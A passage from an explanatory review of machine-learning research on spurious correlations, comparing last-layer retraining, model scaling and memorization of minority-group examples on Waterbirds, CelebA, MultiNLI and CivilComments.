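3. Discard validation pictures at random until all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of the remaining pictures, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random selections and average the weights.

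On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, using only about 500 images to fit 2,048 weights. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets.

These results, like the threshold correction, contradict the claim that networks fail on minority groups because they never learn the core features, since a last layer can only combine the features it receives. The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that the original last layer relies too much on the spurious features and too little on the core ones.

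The memorization hypothesis depends only on the weaker claim. The 2020 experiment on Waterbirds used frozen features, so the large models failed because of their classifiers. Being able to repair the failure in the classifier is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a network trained with ten times the usual weight decay, which raised its worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%. Before retraining, the network resembled the strongly regularized ERM network of 2019, which misclassified most of its minority training pictures. If this one did too, it had learned the core features but made little use of them, even though it had not memorized the minority pictures.

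Discarding examples also seems to work better than reweighting when only the last layer changes. On CelebA's validation pictures, retraining with group-balanced batches gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%, about 21 points less than deep feature reweighting. The two procedures' other differences seem to matter less. Deep feature reweighting still reached 86.0% without the penalty on the weights, and about 85% with a single random selection instead of ten.

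Retraining the last layer may not require many examples from the worst group. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes experiments that varied the share of worst-group examples while keeping the total constant. With balanced classes, retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy even when that share was small. On Waterbirds, retraining worked less well when the share was below 20%, which left fewer than ten worst-group pictures.

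Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, on medical data. They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Where the core features come from

Waterbirds has only 4,795 training pictures, so networks may not learn to recognize birds from them. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effects of ImageNet pretraining and training on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on balanced validation data in each case.

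| Source of the features | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet pretraining. A network that started from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9% before retraining and only 53.9% afterwards. For that network, the claim that it never learned the core features well is close to true. Training on balanced data alone was not enough to learn them either. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation pictures, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

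CelebA is much larger than Waterbirds, and a network could learn to recognize blond hair from the dataset itself. Retraining only the last layer, which left the features unchanged, raised the worst-group accuracy of the network without ImageNet pretraining from 39.8% to 85.0%. CelebA is therefore better evidence that ordinary training can produce good core features that the last layer underuses.

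### Larger models under ERM

Pham and colleagues tested whether larger models trained with ERM do worse on the worst group. They varied the depth or width of three kinds of image network (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and of BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. They trained the models until training accuracy was at or near 100% and averaged each error over the last ten epochs. For ResNet and BERT, they also trained models from random weights.

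Larger models did no worse in any of these comparisons. Among pretrained models, worst-group error fell steadily as size increased on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, it was about 18% lower for ResNet-152 than for ResNet-18. Size made little difference on CelebA, whether the task was to classify hair color or to detect lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Size also made little difference for models that started from random weights.

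These findings are compatible with what Sagawa and colleagues found under reweighting, where increasing model size lowered worst-group accuracy. Under ERM, small models already have poor worst-group accuracy, so increasing model size can't cause the same drop.

Pham and colleagues also enlarged the pretrained network, while the 2020 experiment on Waterbirds enlarged only the classifier. A larger pretrained network probably supplies better features, and a less noisy core feature leaves fewer examples to memorize. When Pham and colleagues used ERM and enlarged only the classifier, worst-group error no longer improved with size and stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 random features. Larger pretrained models may therefore help because they recognize birds better, even if a larger classifier doesn't help.

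LaBonte and colleagues repeated some of these comparisons with balanced classes, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 and five of BERT, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among those that fitted all their training data. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing the size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy.

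On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving as models grew well past the size at which they could fit every training example. On CivilComments, it fell slightly after that point. The effect of fitting all the training data therefore varies among fine-tuned models, depending on how training balances the data and what the model has already learned.

### Memorized or learned?

Fine-tuned models seem to learn features that work on new minority examples, but also to fit the minority examples in their training set in ways that don't carry over to new ones. The best evidence comes from another set of experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, who retrained the last layer either on balanced examples from the original training set or on held-out examples. They also trained networks after removing the minority groups from the training data. On CelebA, they removed only the blond men.

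| Network trained on | Last layer retrained on | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All groups | No retraining | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| All groups | Training examples | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| All groups | Held-out examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| No minority groups | No retraining | 31.9% | 21.7% | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| No minority groups | Training examples | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

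The second and third rows use the same kind of network, but retraining the last layer worked better on held-out examples than on training examples, by 7.6 points on CelebA and 12.1 points on CivilComments. We would expect this if the network had memorized some of its training examples in the layers before the last one. The features of those examples would then make them look easier to classify than new examples from the same group, so a last layer fitted to them would learn the wrong weights.

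The last row supports this interpretation. These networks had not trained on the minority examples before retraining the last layer on them, so they could not have memorized them. On CelebA, their worst-group accuracy was 8.3 points higher than that of networks trained on all groups, even though both retrained the last layer on balanced examples from the training set. The examples of blond men were more useful for retraining the last layer when they had been left out of the main training.

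Kirichenko and colleagues found direct signs of memorization on Waterbirds. They plotted the network's features along the two directions in which they varied most. If the network had trained on the minority pictures, their features were distributed differently from those of new pictures in the same groups. Otherwise, the distributions matched.

The accuracy evidence is weaker on Waterbirds, since removing the minority groups made almost no difference when the last layer was retrained on training images. Removing groups also changes what the network learns from the remaining examples. A cleaner test would train a network on half of the minority examples and then retrain its last layer separately on each half.

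Hill and colleagues tested a related explanation in 2025. They suspected that long training makes the features of all training examples in a class nearly identical, an effect called neural collapse. If so, the majority group would dominate the shared features, and held-out examples would be more useful because their features had not collapsed. But they found no clear collapse in ResNet-50 or BERT, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The spread of features within a class was of the same order of magnitude for training and held-out examples.

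This rules out a general collapse of the features as the main explanation, but not memorization of the minority. Hill and colleagues measured the spread over whole classes, and blond men make up less than 6% of blond people in CelebA, so a change confined to the features of blond men would hardly affect the measured spread.

Retraining on held-out examples helps only if they are better balanced than the training set. When Hill and colleagues gave blond people extra weight throughout training on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was very poor, but retraining only the last layer with balanced classes raised it to about the level of the best class-balanced ERM model. The earlier layers had therefore kept features that worked on new blond men, despite the long training on the same few examples.

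The evidence from text is less settled than these image results. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer on its own training comments raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.4 points, compared with 14.5 points for held-out comments, which suggests considerable memorization. On MultiNLI, the gains were 5.6 points with training examples and 8.8 with held-out examples, and LaBonte and colleagues found that none of their BERT models fitted all the training data. BERT is far smaller than current language models, which may need to memorize fewer exceptions if they already learned the core features in pretraining.
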